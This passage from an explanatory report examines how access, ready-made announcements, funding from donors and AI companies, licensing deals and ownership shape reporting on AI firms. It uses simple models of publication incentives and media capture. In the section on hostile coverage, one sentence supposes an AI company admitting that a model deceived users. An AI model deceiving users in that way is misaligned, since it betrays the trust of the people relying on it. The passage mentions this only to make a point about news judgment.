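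A summary can contain mistakes, so someone has to check it before the paper publishes anything based on it. For a podcast, that means finding the passage, listening to it and making sure the speaker wasn't joking or quoting someone else. Suppose a tool goes through 80 one-hour episodes a week and flags 40 passages that take six minutes each to check, or four hours in total. If a reporter also listens to eight full episodes to see what the tool has missed, the work takes 12 hours instead of 80.

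The saving on a whole investigation would be much smaller. The earlier estimate was $615,000 for two reporters investigating an AI company for 18 months. If they spent a quarter of their time going through documents, and AI tools cut that time by 85%, the total would fall by about $88,000, or 14%, before paying for the tools. The reporters would still have to find insiders, earn their trust and persuade lawyers that the story was safe to publish.

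A reporter who pastes a leaked OpenAI memo into ChatGPT gives a copy to the company that is trying to find the source. Running an open-weight model on the newsroom's own computers avoids this, but a small newspaper may have nobody who can set one up.

Local reporting could benefit more, since council meetings and public contracts are long, numerous and mostly not confidential. One reporter with a good transcription tool could follow ten councils and attend only the meetings with something important on the agenda. Whether that leads to more investigations depends on what publishers do with the savings. CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that the company had begun naming "AI champions," staff willing to try the new tools, including Nicole Blanchard, an investigative reporter at the *Idaho Statesman*. Eight months later, McClatchy made heavy cuts at the *Statesman* and other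 papers.

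## How does the need for access affect coverage?

Reporters who are short of time rely more on what companies give them. An AI company can offer interviews with its executives or let a reporter try a model before its release. It can brief reporters under *embargo*, giving them the news early if they promise not to publish it before a set time. Its staff can explain things "on background," which lets a reporter use the information without naming them. In CJR's *One Company, One Beat*, Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon for *The Washington Post*, says technology companies also hold events with demonstrations, food and one-on-one interviews to get their own story out.

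The journalism website Poynter (2022) reported that a company may respond to a negative article by cutting off a reporter's access to executives or ignoring simple questions. Virginia's largest utility refused to talk to reporters from *The Virginian-Pilot*, whose coverage it called unfair. Other companies offered exclusive interviews in exchange for dropping a damaging story. Reporting that depends on a source's continued cooperation is called *access journalism*, and reporters may soften it to keep that cooperation.

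### What a critical story costs a reporter

A reporter and a company deal with each other repeatedly, so what one does today affects what the other offers later. A critical story brings the reporter and the news organization a gain, G, once. If the company retaliates, they lose access worth A in every later period. Future access is worth less than access today, so each period's loss shrinks by a discount factor, d, which is between 0 and 1. It is lower for a reporter who may soon move to another subject. The total loss is

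A × d + A × d² + A × d³ + … = A × d/(1 − d)

and publishing pays if

G > A × d/(1 − d)

Some reporters cover little besides one or two AI companies. The Information, a technology news site, made OpenAI and Anthropic one reporter's beat in August 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Muppidi to cover OpenAI for The Information*). In June 2026, it made OpenAI another reporter's primary beat (Roush, 2026, *The Information’s Woo moves to the OpenAI beat*).

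Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reporter on such a beat has an A of $3,000 per three-month period, a d of 0.95 and a G of $40,000. The lost access is worth $3,000 × 0.95/0.05, or $57,000. This is more than G, so the reporter does better by holding the story back. A magazine writer with the same story who will never return to the company has no future access to lose, so A is zero and the writer does better by publishing.

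The beat reporter's calculation changes easily, as the table shows.

| Situation | Gain from publishing | Loss from publishing | Does publishing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat reporter loses access for good | $40,000 | $57,000 | No |
| Reporter will probably change beats soon (d = 0.8) | $40,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Company relents after three years | $40,000 | $26,000 | Yes |
| A competitor will probably get the story | $61,000 | $57,000 | Yes |
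| Story attracts new inside sources | $40,000 | $38,000 | Yes |
| Magazine writer who won't return | $40,000 | $0 | Yes |

The competitor row assumes a 70% chance that another outlet publishes the story first, which would cost the reporter's outlet $30,000 in lost readers and reputation. Publishing avoids that expected loss of $21,000. With these numbers, publishing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above about 57%. Two reporters with the same facts could therefore both stay silent because each expects the other to stay silent, or both publish because each fears being second. Competition can also strengthen a company's threat, because the company can punish one outlet and still reach the public by giving its interviews to another.

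The inside-sources row assumes that unhappy employees notice the story and start calling the reporter, which is worth $1,000 a quarter. Jesse Eisinger, an editor at ProPublica, describes this trade in CJR's *Access Isn't Everything* (2026): whistleblowers often go to ProPublica, but high-level officials are harder to reach because they assume no good can come of responding. A may already be small for some beat reporters. The four reporters in CJR's article on single-company beats rarely get access to the companies' leaders and do much of their work through employees and outsiders.

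A reporter can also keep a company happy without going as far as holding back a whole story. Dropping a paragraph or choosing a gentler word can be enough, and readers won't notice. Chuck Todd, a former NBC News host, wondered in TheWrap's *The Media Front* whether he had worded things carefully to avoid spoiling a booking for *Today*, the network's morning show. Todd was speaking hypothetically, but his example shows that the access at risk may belong to a colleague. A magazine writer who will never return to an AI company might still have an editor who wants its chief executive to speak at the magazine's conference.

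News organizations can lower d by moving reporters between beats. Jemele Hill asked for a new beat after six years covering Michigan State University's football and basketball teams because she worried about "getting too chummy" with the people she wrote about, according to CJR's *Who Sets the Narrative of Public Life* (2026). The author Michael Wolff doesn't think a reporter can be too close. On a technical subject like AI, rotating reporters also wastes their specialist knowledge.

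### The company needs coverage too

A company that stops talking to a reporter loses a chance to influence what that reporter writes. That chance matters most when the company needs the public's attention or forgiveness. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and immediately removed older models that some users had become attached to, which set off the largest user backlash in its history. A week later, it invited ten reporters to dinner in San Francisco with Altman and other executives. *My dinner with Altman*, published in the technology newsletter Platformer, says that companies usually hold such dinners off the record, if they make their chief executives available at all. OpenAI put this one on the record, apart from some comments over dessert, and the executives answered nearly every question.

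The columnist thought the company was clearly doing damage control, but Altman gave the reporters a useful admission that OpenAI had "screwed some things up in the rollout." He also told them that revenue from selling other businesses access to its models had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch, a flattering figure that they could not check.

Reporters can use a company's need for coverage to bargain. Brooks Barnes, who covers Disney for *The New York Times*, told CJR that he tells the company he is writing a story and would like its side, but will go ahead regardless. He never asks whether it will make someone available. If the company believes him, it knows that refusing an interview would only keep its explanation out of the article.

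This works less well if the company has another way to reach people. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent its early years courting reporters, and in 2015 *The New Yorker* ran an admiring profile of its cofounder Marc Andreessen. According to The Nation (2026), the firm soured on the press after reporters asked critical questions about it and one of its investments. It then hired journalists to run its own media operation. OpenAI has also bought a show. Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don’t Apply. We’re Not a Typical Company* (2026) quotes Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, saying that the standard communications playbook "just doesn't apply to us."

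A company's own channels are good for announcing products to people who already like it. They are less likely to convince someone who suspects the company of hiding something, because that person will discount what it says. So AI companies will probably still need independent reporters most when those reporters have the hardest questions.

### Karen Hao and other cases

Karen Hao was the first journalist to profile OpenAI. She spent three days inside the company in 2019, and *MIT Technology Review* published her article in 2020. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hao recalls writing that OpenAI claimed to be transparent and collaborative but was secretive and competitive. She says the company was "deeply unhappy" with the profile and refused to talk to her for three years.

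In the invented example, a ban of that length costs a beat reporter about $26,000, less than the story brings in. Hao's ban doesn't seem to have harmed her career much either. She later wrote *Empire of AI*, a critical book about OpenAI that Reformed Journal calls deeply reported. Her readers may have lost more, since for three years her articles would have lacked any corrections or explanations OpenAI could have offered.

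Only OpenAI knows exactly why it stopped talking to Hao. Someone at the company may have thought the profile was unfair, and a company has no duty to give interviews to everyone who wants one. Altman came close to replying publicly in spring 2025, shortly before Hao's book appeared. He wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the coming books about it and him, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He complained that some people were intent on "twisting things" but didn't name Hao. He also wrote that Vance was the only author OpenAI had let into its meetings.

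Favored authors sometimes write things a company would dislike. Hagey's biography of Altman reports that senior employees at his first company, Loopt, twice asked its board to fire him. Like the magazine writer in the model, a book author gets most of the reward at once and can then move on to another subject.

Companies can attack reporters as well as withhold interviews. In 2015, Edward Niedermeyer reported that Tesla, the carmaker run by Elon Musk, was using a sham battery-swapping station to collect valuable environmental credits. Niedermeyer told CJR that Tesla attacked him in a blog post, which an anonymous source said Musk had drafted, and that abuse on social media followed. The model leaves out this kind of retaliation, which would hurt a magazine writer as much as a beat reporter. Musk now also runs xAI, so anyone planning a critical story about that company has reason to consider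 the risk of similar treatment.

These few cases can't show how often access changes coverage, because reporters who soften a story to keep their access have good reason not to admit it. Those whom a company cuts off can talk about it in interviews, and doing so may even help sell a book.

### Stories that arrive ready-made

A company can also influence coverage without threatening anyone, by making favorable stories easier to produce. In 1982 the communications scholar Oscar Gandy used the term *information subsidy* for ready-made material that a company gives reporters, which reduces the time and money needed to report the stories it wants told. For an AI company, this might be an announcement with charts, quotations, a video and an expert available for interviews that afternoon.

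Suppose a reporter needs three hours to turn an announcement into an article and 60 hours to find and check an original story. The reporter can write 20 articles from announcements in the time the original takes. Even if the original attracts ten times as many readers as each of them, the 20 together attract twice as many as the original. The company hasn't had to ask for anything, and all 20 articles may be accurate, but the public hears more about new products than about what went wrong while the company was building them.

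Many newspaper, magazine and broadcast stories start with public relations specialists, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Public Relations Specialists*, which counted about 314,500 such jobs in the United States in 2025. The bureau's *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* counted 49,300 reporting jobs in 2024, so there were about 6.4 public relations specialists for each reporter. The median specialist earned $69,780 in 2024 and the median reporter $60,280, which gives reporters who know a subject well a reason to move into public relations.

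The ratio of public relations specialists to reporters depends heavily on whom the government counts. BuzzStream, which sells software to publicists, compares two official surveys in *How Many Journalists Are There in the US?* (2026). The labor bureau's survey of employers leaves out freelancers and shows 7.2 specialists per reporter in 2025, up from 1.8 in 1999. The Census Bureau's survey asks households about people's main jobs, so it includes freelancers. It shows a ratio of only 1.8 in 2024, hardly changed since 2018.

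The employers' survey shows the ratio's long-term rise more clearly than its exact level. Pew Research Center used the same kind of data to calculate ratios of 3.2 in 2004, 5.3 in 2009 and 4.6 in 2013. The labor bureau changed its methods in 2021 and 2022, but the ratio had already more than tripled by 2020. None of these figures is specific to AI companies. Schools, government agencies and hospitals employ many of the specialists, and many specialists mainly work on social media posts rather than calling reporters.

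Newsroom cuts make ready-made material more attractive. *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a study of how local media cover local companies, considers whether outlets with little money for critical reporting are more likely to repeat the tone of company press releases. It also tests whether local media flatter companies because their readers work there, but the evidence doesn't support that explanation.

### Who sets the agenda?

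Research on business news suggests that the timing and emphasis of company announcements matter even to investors. In *Who Writes the News?*, Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura examined more than 500 mergers between 2000 and 2008 in which the buyer paid with its own shares. Such a buyer can pay with fewer shares if its share price rises during the talks. According to the University of Michigan's summary of the study, companies issued more news than usual during negotiations, and even stale news could briefly raise share prices if enough outlets repeated it. An AI company about to raise money or buy a competitor with its own shares has the same incentive to issue more news.

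In *The Media and Asset Prices* (2003), Dyck and Zingales studied companies that announced two profit figures, one calculated under standard accounting rules and another that left out certain costs. Share prices responded more to whichever figure the press emphasized. They explained friendly business coverage as an exchange in which reporters get information and companies get favorable treatment. If a newspaper's choice of which figure to emphasize can sway investors, it can probably also sway readers with nothing at stake.

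*An Industry-Led Debate* (J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, 2018), a well-known early study of AI coverage in Britain, analyzed 760 articles that six news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the reporters' sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

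Those figures measure whom reporters quote, not how favorable the coverage is, since an article can quote a company and then contradict it. They also date from four years before ChatGPT. Lawsuits, legislative hearings and employee departures have since given reporters many more critics to call, so industry's share of the sources may well have fallen. But companies now release new models every few weeks, and reporters feel they have to cover each announcement the same day.

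### What access is good for

Access can make a critical story better. In Eisinger's experience, people who are shown a solid set of facts about themselves often respond with context or corrections. Altman had good reason to refuse interviews for the *New Yorker* investigation of his honesty, but he spoke to Farrow and Marantz more than a dozen times. OpenAI also let them interview him at its headquarters, where an employee gave them a tour. His explanations appear throughout the article, often right after an allegation, so readers can compare the two.

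In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that he spent many hours on the phone with Altman as the reporters were finishing their article. He left out some material because Altman persuaded him that it could be sensationalist, even if it was true. A critic of access journalism could call this softening, though a fair reporter should make such cuts when the subject of a story has a good argument. Readers can't see what Farrow left out, but he had less to gain from pleasing Altman than a reporter who would need OpenAI's help again the following week, and the published article was still critical.

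Interviews also commit people to answers that a reporter can check. The outside investigation into Altman's firing ended in oral briefings instead of a written report, so Farrow asked who had received them. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received them. Someone with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie, though Farrow said Altman might have been misinformed.

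OpenAI gave the reporters plenty of time with Altman, but its representative dismissed their request to interview researchers working on existential safety. A chief executive is practiced at interviews and can speak for hours without revealing test results. An engineer might be less careful, which is one reason companies prefer to choose who talks to reporters.

Reporters can also work without access. When *The Boston Globe* investigated sexual abuse by priests, the city's cardinal refused to meet the reporters or even look at faxed questions. The newspaper had court records and victims' accounts, and the cardinal resigned within a year. "Investigative journalism has almost nothing to do with access journalism," Michael Rezendes, one of the reporters, told CJR. Piper's articles on OpenAI's exit agreements and Horwitz's on Meta's chatbot rules also began with documents. Both reporters still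 asked the companies for comment, and Meta confirmed that its document was authentic, which made the story much harder to dismiss.

### Is the coverage too hostile?

Some people in the industry think coverage is too harsh rather than too soft. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes an effort by OpenAI and its allies to counter the negative picture of AI that has become common in the media. They had grown more aggressive toward both reporters and critics. One observer contrasted a reflective interview that Altman gave a *New York Times* columnist in 2021 with his combative appearance on one of the newspaper's podcasts in 2025. OpenAI also complained privately to NBC News about an article on OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticized the company. It objected to who had paid the reporter but didn't dispute what the article said.

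Reporters may have a good reason to favor bad news. Goldman and Martel built a mathematical model in which companies can distort their announcements and journalists choose which to report. The prospect of coverage leads companies to distort more, and journalists favor negative news because companies distort it less than positive news. Coverage still makes share prices more informative on average. By this logic, an AI company's admission that a model deceived users deserves more attention than its praise for the same model.

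The complaint is more persuasive when it is about how common a problem is. A chatbot that helps someone with a tax form isn't news, so a person who learns about AI only from investigations would probably overestimate how often it does harm. Reporters can reduce this error by saying how many cases they looked at and how they found them.

Reporters usually can't say how many cases there are, because only the company has the records. At a dinner in San Francisco, Altman told reporters that "a very small percentage" of people had intense relationships with ChatGPT's models, but Platformer's account includes no figure. If a chatbot had 500 million users, a tenth of 1% of them would be 500,000 people.

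## Who funds reporting on AI companies, and can the money bias it?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that places reporters in newsrooms, and not NBC, paid the salary of the NBC reporter whose article OpenAI complained about. The money came mostly from donors who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI also gives money to newsrooms and pays publishers to use their articles. News organizations short of cash have good reason to accept money from either source.

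### Donors who worry about AI

Tarbell started in 2022 and had received about $26 million by October 2026, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, provided 89% of the money. It gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, gave another 8%.

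Tarbell's fellows train for three months and then work for nine months as reporters at outlets such as CBS News and *Time*. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows. There were seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

In October 2026, Tarbell promised newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. That would pay for about 16 investigations at the earlier estimate of $615,000 each. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reports that NPR's Power and Influence team will get $250,000. Another $480,000 goes to *Machine Gods*, a show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reports that Tarbell's earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000.

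The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit separate from the Pulitzer Prizes, spends much less per reporter. Its AI Accountability Network supported 35 fellows reporting in 29 countries over its first four rounds, according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network*. The nine fellows for 2026–27 can receive up to $25,000 each, or $225,000 in total. They mostly investigate how governments and companies use AI on people, in areas like policing and welfare, and only one is based in the United States. So the program probably won't produce many stories from inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

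### Money from AI companies

According to Tofel's *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, plus several large one-off gifts. Tofel, who once ran ProPublica's business side, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, far ahead of Microsoft and Google. Anthropic had not made similar gifts.

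Much of OpenAI's money for journalism passes through two nonprofits, both of which have hired Tofel as a consultant. One is the American Journalism Project, which funds local news. OpenAI gave it $5 million in 2023 and later promised another $5 million over two years. The two deals also included a total of $8 million in credits for OpenAI's products (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*). The other is the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, to which OpenAI committed another $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits in September 2026 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

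These grants mostly help newsrooms build AI tools and hire engineers. Reporters could use the tools to search public records faster, but the money doesn't pay anyone to investigate OpenAI. Tom Rubin, an OpenAI executive, told Axios that the partnerships show "that the technology can benefit society." Tofel thinks OpenAI almost certainly sees them as marketing that may also weaken support for regulation and taxes.

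Tofel also objects that the grants could make newsrooms dependent on OpenAI. Facebook was a major funder of news until it stopped, and Google largely reversed course too, so newsrooms shouldn't count on OpenAI's money lasting. The grants also matter far more to the newsrooms than to OpenAI. The $25 million is about 0.02% of the $122 billion that the company raised in a single funding round announced in spring 2026. The Pulitzer Center goes further than Tofel, accusing large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*.

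*Licensing deals*, in which an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles, can involve much more money. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits. A publisher selling something it owns has less reason to feel grateful than one that received a grant, but it will probably want the buyer to renew.

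Some of the most damaging stories about AI companies came from outlets with such deals. The *Journal* revealed the canceled release of GPT-6.1 Astra two years after News Corp signed with OpenAI. *The New Yorker* published its investigation of Altman after its owner, Condé Nast, also signed with OpenAI. Reuters exposed Meta's chatbot rules ten months after agreeing to supply the chatbot with news. These cases show that the deals don't reliably prevent critical reporting, but we can't tell from them whether the same outlets dropped smaller stories.

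Axios has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which is also helping it launch local editions in cities including Pittsburgh and Kansas City. If an AI company proposed a data center near one of those cities, the reporter covering it might hold a job that OpenAI's money helped create.

### The complaint to NBC

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to the technology news site Futurism. The subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, were part of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk. One went to Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that helped publish the *OpenAI Files*. Johnston said the company wanted to know about every former employee and every congressional office the group had spoken to.

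Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the AI safety nonprofit Encode, publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that the company had served Calvin with two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding.

OpenAI pointed out to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a note about the connection, as Tani reported in Semafor that December. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor it was "telling" that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

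OpenAI had a point about the missing disclosure. NBC should have said from the start that the institute had given money to the organization paying the reporter, because readers of an article about a dispute between OpenAI and the institute would want to know that. But the amount was small. Manifund lists $150,000 from the institute, less than 1% of what Tarbell has raised. Even if the institute's share of Tarbell's funding was ten times as large when NBC published the article, it would have covered only about $4,000 of a $70,000 salary.

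The main facts also didn't depend on the reporter's opinions. Recipients of the subpoenas described them publicly under their own names, and OpenAI defended sending them. Crosson's reply is therefore a good defense of this article, but a weaker one of the fellowship as a whole, because a funder can influence which true stories reporters look for.

Tani thought Tarbell's fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But Tani also argued that, with trust in the media at a record low, editors should think carefully before taking in journalists paid by an outside group with an ideology.

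### Does Tarbell have an agenda?

The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* links Tarbell's donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think AI could destroy humanity. The article reports that safety and regulation were among the topics the 2025 fellows covered most. It also notes that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, so outside money affected who was there to report.

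Some of the Tarbell Center's own statements support the critics. In a fundraising appeal, it listed journalists' skepticism that AI might soon transform society, or pose risks on that scale, as one of the obstacles to good coverage. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a recruitment notice on an effective altruist forum, said that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals." A group that wanted more reporting on AI regardless of what it found would probably have worded these statements differently.

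Two of Tarbell's donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, have also invested in Anthropic, one of the companies its fellows cover. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If a fellow's reporting damages OpenAI, it may therefore help a competitor in which Tarbell's funders have held a stake, even if nobody at Tarbell wants that.

The best argument for the fellowship is that it pays for work the market neglects, such as investigating flawed safety tests. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows have interviewed, wrote that they had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer errors than more senior journalists. But Hobbhahn had recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, and he based his view on a few personal encounters.

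### The price of silence

*Media capture* occurs when the people or organizations that the press should scrutinize influence its coverage through ownership, money or favors. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) modeled how a government could capture news outlets by paying them to suppress a damaging story. The same reasoning applies to a company.

Suppose n outlets have the story. If all the others stay silent, the last one can publish an exclusive worth a. The company therefore has to offer every outlet at least a, since otherwise one of them would do better by publishing. It also has to hide the payments, perhaps by overpaying for advertising, so each dollar that reaches an outlet costs the company τ dollars. If the company gains r from keeping the story secret, silence is worth buying when

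r > n × τ × a

The table uses an invented r of $10 million. An exclusive is worth $300,000, as in the earlier example of the company that kept users' conversations.

| Situation | n | τ | Cost of silence | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outlets have the story | 5 | 2 | $3 million | Yes |
| Twenty outlets have it | 20 | 2 | $12 million | No |
| Five outlets, but payments are hard to hide | 5 | 8 | $12 million | No |
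| One outlet has it | 1 | 2 | $600,000 | Yes |

Competition protects the public in this model because a company that wants to suppress a story has to pay every outlet the full value of an exclusive. But Besley and Prat assume that all the outlets have the same information. An investigation of an AI company often begins with one reporter and one set of documents, as in the last row, where silence costs the company least. Much of the protection returns if the source can take the documents to another newspaper.

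Grants and licensing deals could lower τ, since they give a company an ordinary, legal way to pay news outlets. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or any other AI company has used one to suppress a story. Tarbell's donors have no obvious way to buy silence about OpenAI, and would presumably prefer more stories about it. For these donors, the model better describes the risk that they could suppress stories about Anthropic or the AI safety movement.

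Money can also soften coverage without any agreement between the funder and the outlet. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Gurun and Butler (2012) found that local media used fewer negative words about local companies than about companies from elsewhere. They linked this slant to how much the companies spent on local advertising. A company might also advertise more when it has good news, which could explain part of the pattern. Still, an editor can tell which stories would annoy an advertiser without hearing from it.

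### Has anyone measured this in AI coverage?

Apparently no one has compared funded reporters' coverage of AI with other reporters' coverage. The *Examiner*'s review comes closest, but it describes no such comparison. Anyone covering AI in 2025 would have written about safety and regulation, because companies, lawmakers and grieving parents were all arguing about them. The review's list of worrying topics also includes data centers' energy use and students cheating with AI, which have little to do with human extinction.

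A better study would compare the fellows with colleagues covering the same subject at the same outlet. To test OpenAI's influence, a researcher could use the difference-in-differences method to compare an outlet's coverage of OpenAI and Google before and after it signed a deal with OpenAI. If the share of negative articles fell from 40% to 35% for OpenAI and from 40% to 38% for Google, the estimated effect of the deal would be a fall of three percentage points.

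To distinguish an effect this small from chance, the researcher would need roughly 4,000 articles in each of the four groups (before and after the deal, for each company), far more than most outlets publish on the subject. Combining articles from many outlets would help, but the data would still omit stories that editors never assigned.

### Owners, lawsuits and a talk show

A news outlet's owner can suppress coverage without paying anyone. Jeff Bezos owns *The Washington Post* and is the founder and executive chair of Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. In November 2025, *The New York Times* reported that he was also becoming co-chief executive of an AI startup called Project Prometheus. Bezos had already shown that he was willing to overrule the *Post*'s opinion editors when he blocked the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris.

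There is no public evidence that Bezos has interfered with the *Post*'s news coverage of AI, and the paper broke the story of the whistleblowers' letter about OpenAI. It has since laid off most of its technology reporters, including the one who covered Amazon, but an owner who only wanted to save money might have made the same cuts. Bezos's interests are most likely to affect coverage of a story that only the *Post* has.

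Other publishers, including *The New York Times* and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital, have sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. A publisher suing OpenAI might benefit from articles that turn the public against the company, while one with a licensing deal might prefer to keep it happy. Readers can sometimes compare coverage from both kinds of publisher. For example, the *Times* and the *Journal* both reported that OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, although the *Times* was suing OpenAI and the *Journal*'s owner was being paid by it.

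A reporter's private life can also create a conflict of interest. *What was Hard Fork?* (Newton, 2026) opens with a disclosure that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic. If the fiancé owns shares in the company, as employees of AI companies often do, their household could have a much larger financial stake in Anthropic's success than in Tarbell's grant to *Machine Gods*.

In April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily three-hour talk show about technology and business. TBPN had expected about $5 million in advertising revenue for 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). According to the television station KQ2, the *Financial Times* reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions," and OpenAI declined to comment on the figure. A price of $200 million would be about 40 times the show's expected 2025 advertising revenue. OpenAI also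 planned to wind down the show's advertising business, so it can't have bought TBPN for the ad income.

OpenAI says the contract guarantees that TBPN can choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions. But the show reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, and OpenAI (2026) announced that the hosts would also help with its marketing. Without advertisers, TBPN depends entirely on OpenAI. If OpenAI broke its promise, the hosts could object or leave, but the audience might never find out.

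The sale of TBPN probably didn't reduce scrutiny of OpenAI much. Martin Peers of The Information called the promise of independence "irrelevant," because TBPN was never likely to do a hard-hitting story about OpenAI. One of its hosts, John Coogan, had known Altman for about 13 years, and Altman had invested in Coogan's first company. The sale may hurt the show's interviews more, since executives at rival companies now have a reason to decline them.

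### Do the safeguards work?

An *editorial firewall* is a rule that keeps a newsroom's funders from influencing its reporting. Tarbell told Semafor that it has two, one between its donors and its work and another between itself and the newsrooms. Roose said that Newton had worked with Tarbell at the newsletter Platformer and that Tarbell had not interfered. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the newsrooms' editors direct the fellows. A similar rule covers OpenAI's money. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires donors to accept the editorial independence of the newsrooms it supports.

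Firewalls can stop a donor from ordering a story or killing one, but the donor still decides what to fund. Suppose ten reporters cover AI and three of them focus on its dangers. If a donor pays for two more who do the same, the share focused on dangers rises from 30% to 42%, even if the donor has no influence over any article. OpenAI's grants could have a similar effect by paying for engineers at newspapers that can't afford another investigative reporter. Host newsrooms also interview Tarbell's candidates, which limits Tarbell's control over who gets a place. But a fellow who hopes for another year of funding may still feel pressure to please Tarbell.

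Disclosure lets readers allow for a possible bias. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support, while the American Journalism Project generally names those who give $5,000 or more in a year. Tofel argues that when a nonprofit passes an AI company's money to a newsroom to build a tool, the newsroom should name both the nonprofit and the company. The same rule would have helped NBC's readers, since few could have guessed who funds Tarbell. Axios sets a good example by ending its article about OpenAI's local news grants with a description of its own deal with OpenAI.

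Readers have little reason to research a donor they have never heard of, and people who hear about a story elsewhere probably won't see its funding disclosure. A disclosure also can't show readers that an editor decided not to run an article.

Having many funders makes it easier to offend one of them. Tofel is less worried about individuals who have made money from AI than about AI companies, partly because there will probably be many such donors with different motives. Tarbell has 11 funders, which sounds safe until one looks at the amounts. Economists measure concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. Using Tarbell's four largest funders, since the others are too small to matter, this gives

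1 ÷ (0.889² + 0.081² + 0.023² + 0.006²) = 1.25

Tarbell's funding is therefore about as concentrated as if it came from 1.25 equal funders. Most of its 11 funders also seem to share a concern about AI risk, so replacing one with another might not change much. Funding for Lenfest's latest round of AI fellowships is even more concentrated, since all of it comes from OpenAI.

The newsrooms themselves can be much less dependent on any one funder. Losing $250,000 would hardly affect NPR as a whole, although it might affect the team that receives the money. Proof News, a nonprofit outlet that investigates technology, lists six donors, including research foundations and the search company DuckDuckGo. It could probably risk annoying any one of them more easily than Tarbell could risk annoying Coefficient Giving.

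A newsroom can also refuse money, but Tofel has long opposed vetting donors for their politics or business practices. He argues that a list of banned donors makes people doubt the newsroom can cover those donors fairly, and seems to endorse everyone not on it. He thinks newsrooms could accept OpenAI's grants if they also spent a comparable amount on holding AI companies accountable. That would be expensive for a small newspaper, which may have applied for the grant because it couldn't afford more reporters.

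In September 2026, Tarbell returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, a funding platform. It objected to Manifund hiring Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The refund was about 0.1% of what Tarbell has raised, so it doesn't show whether Tarbell would turn down money from Coefficient Giving. Semafor gave up more in 2025, when it ended an agreement with a Tarbell fellow after several weeks, having published none of the fellow's work. A newsroom that did the same without a budget for a replacement would have one fewer reporter covering AI.
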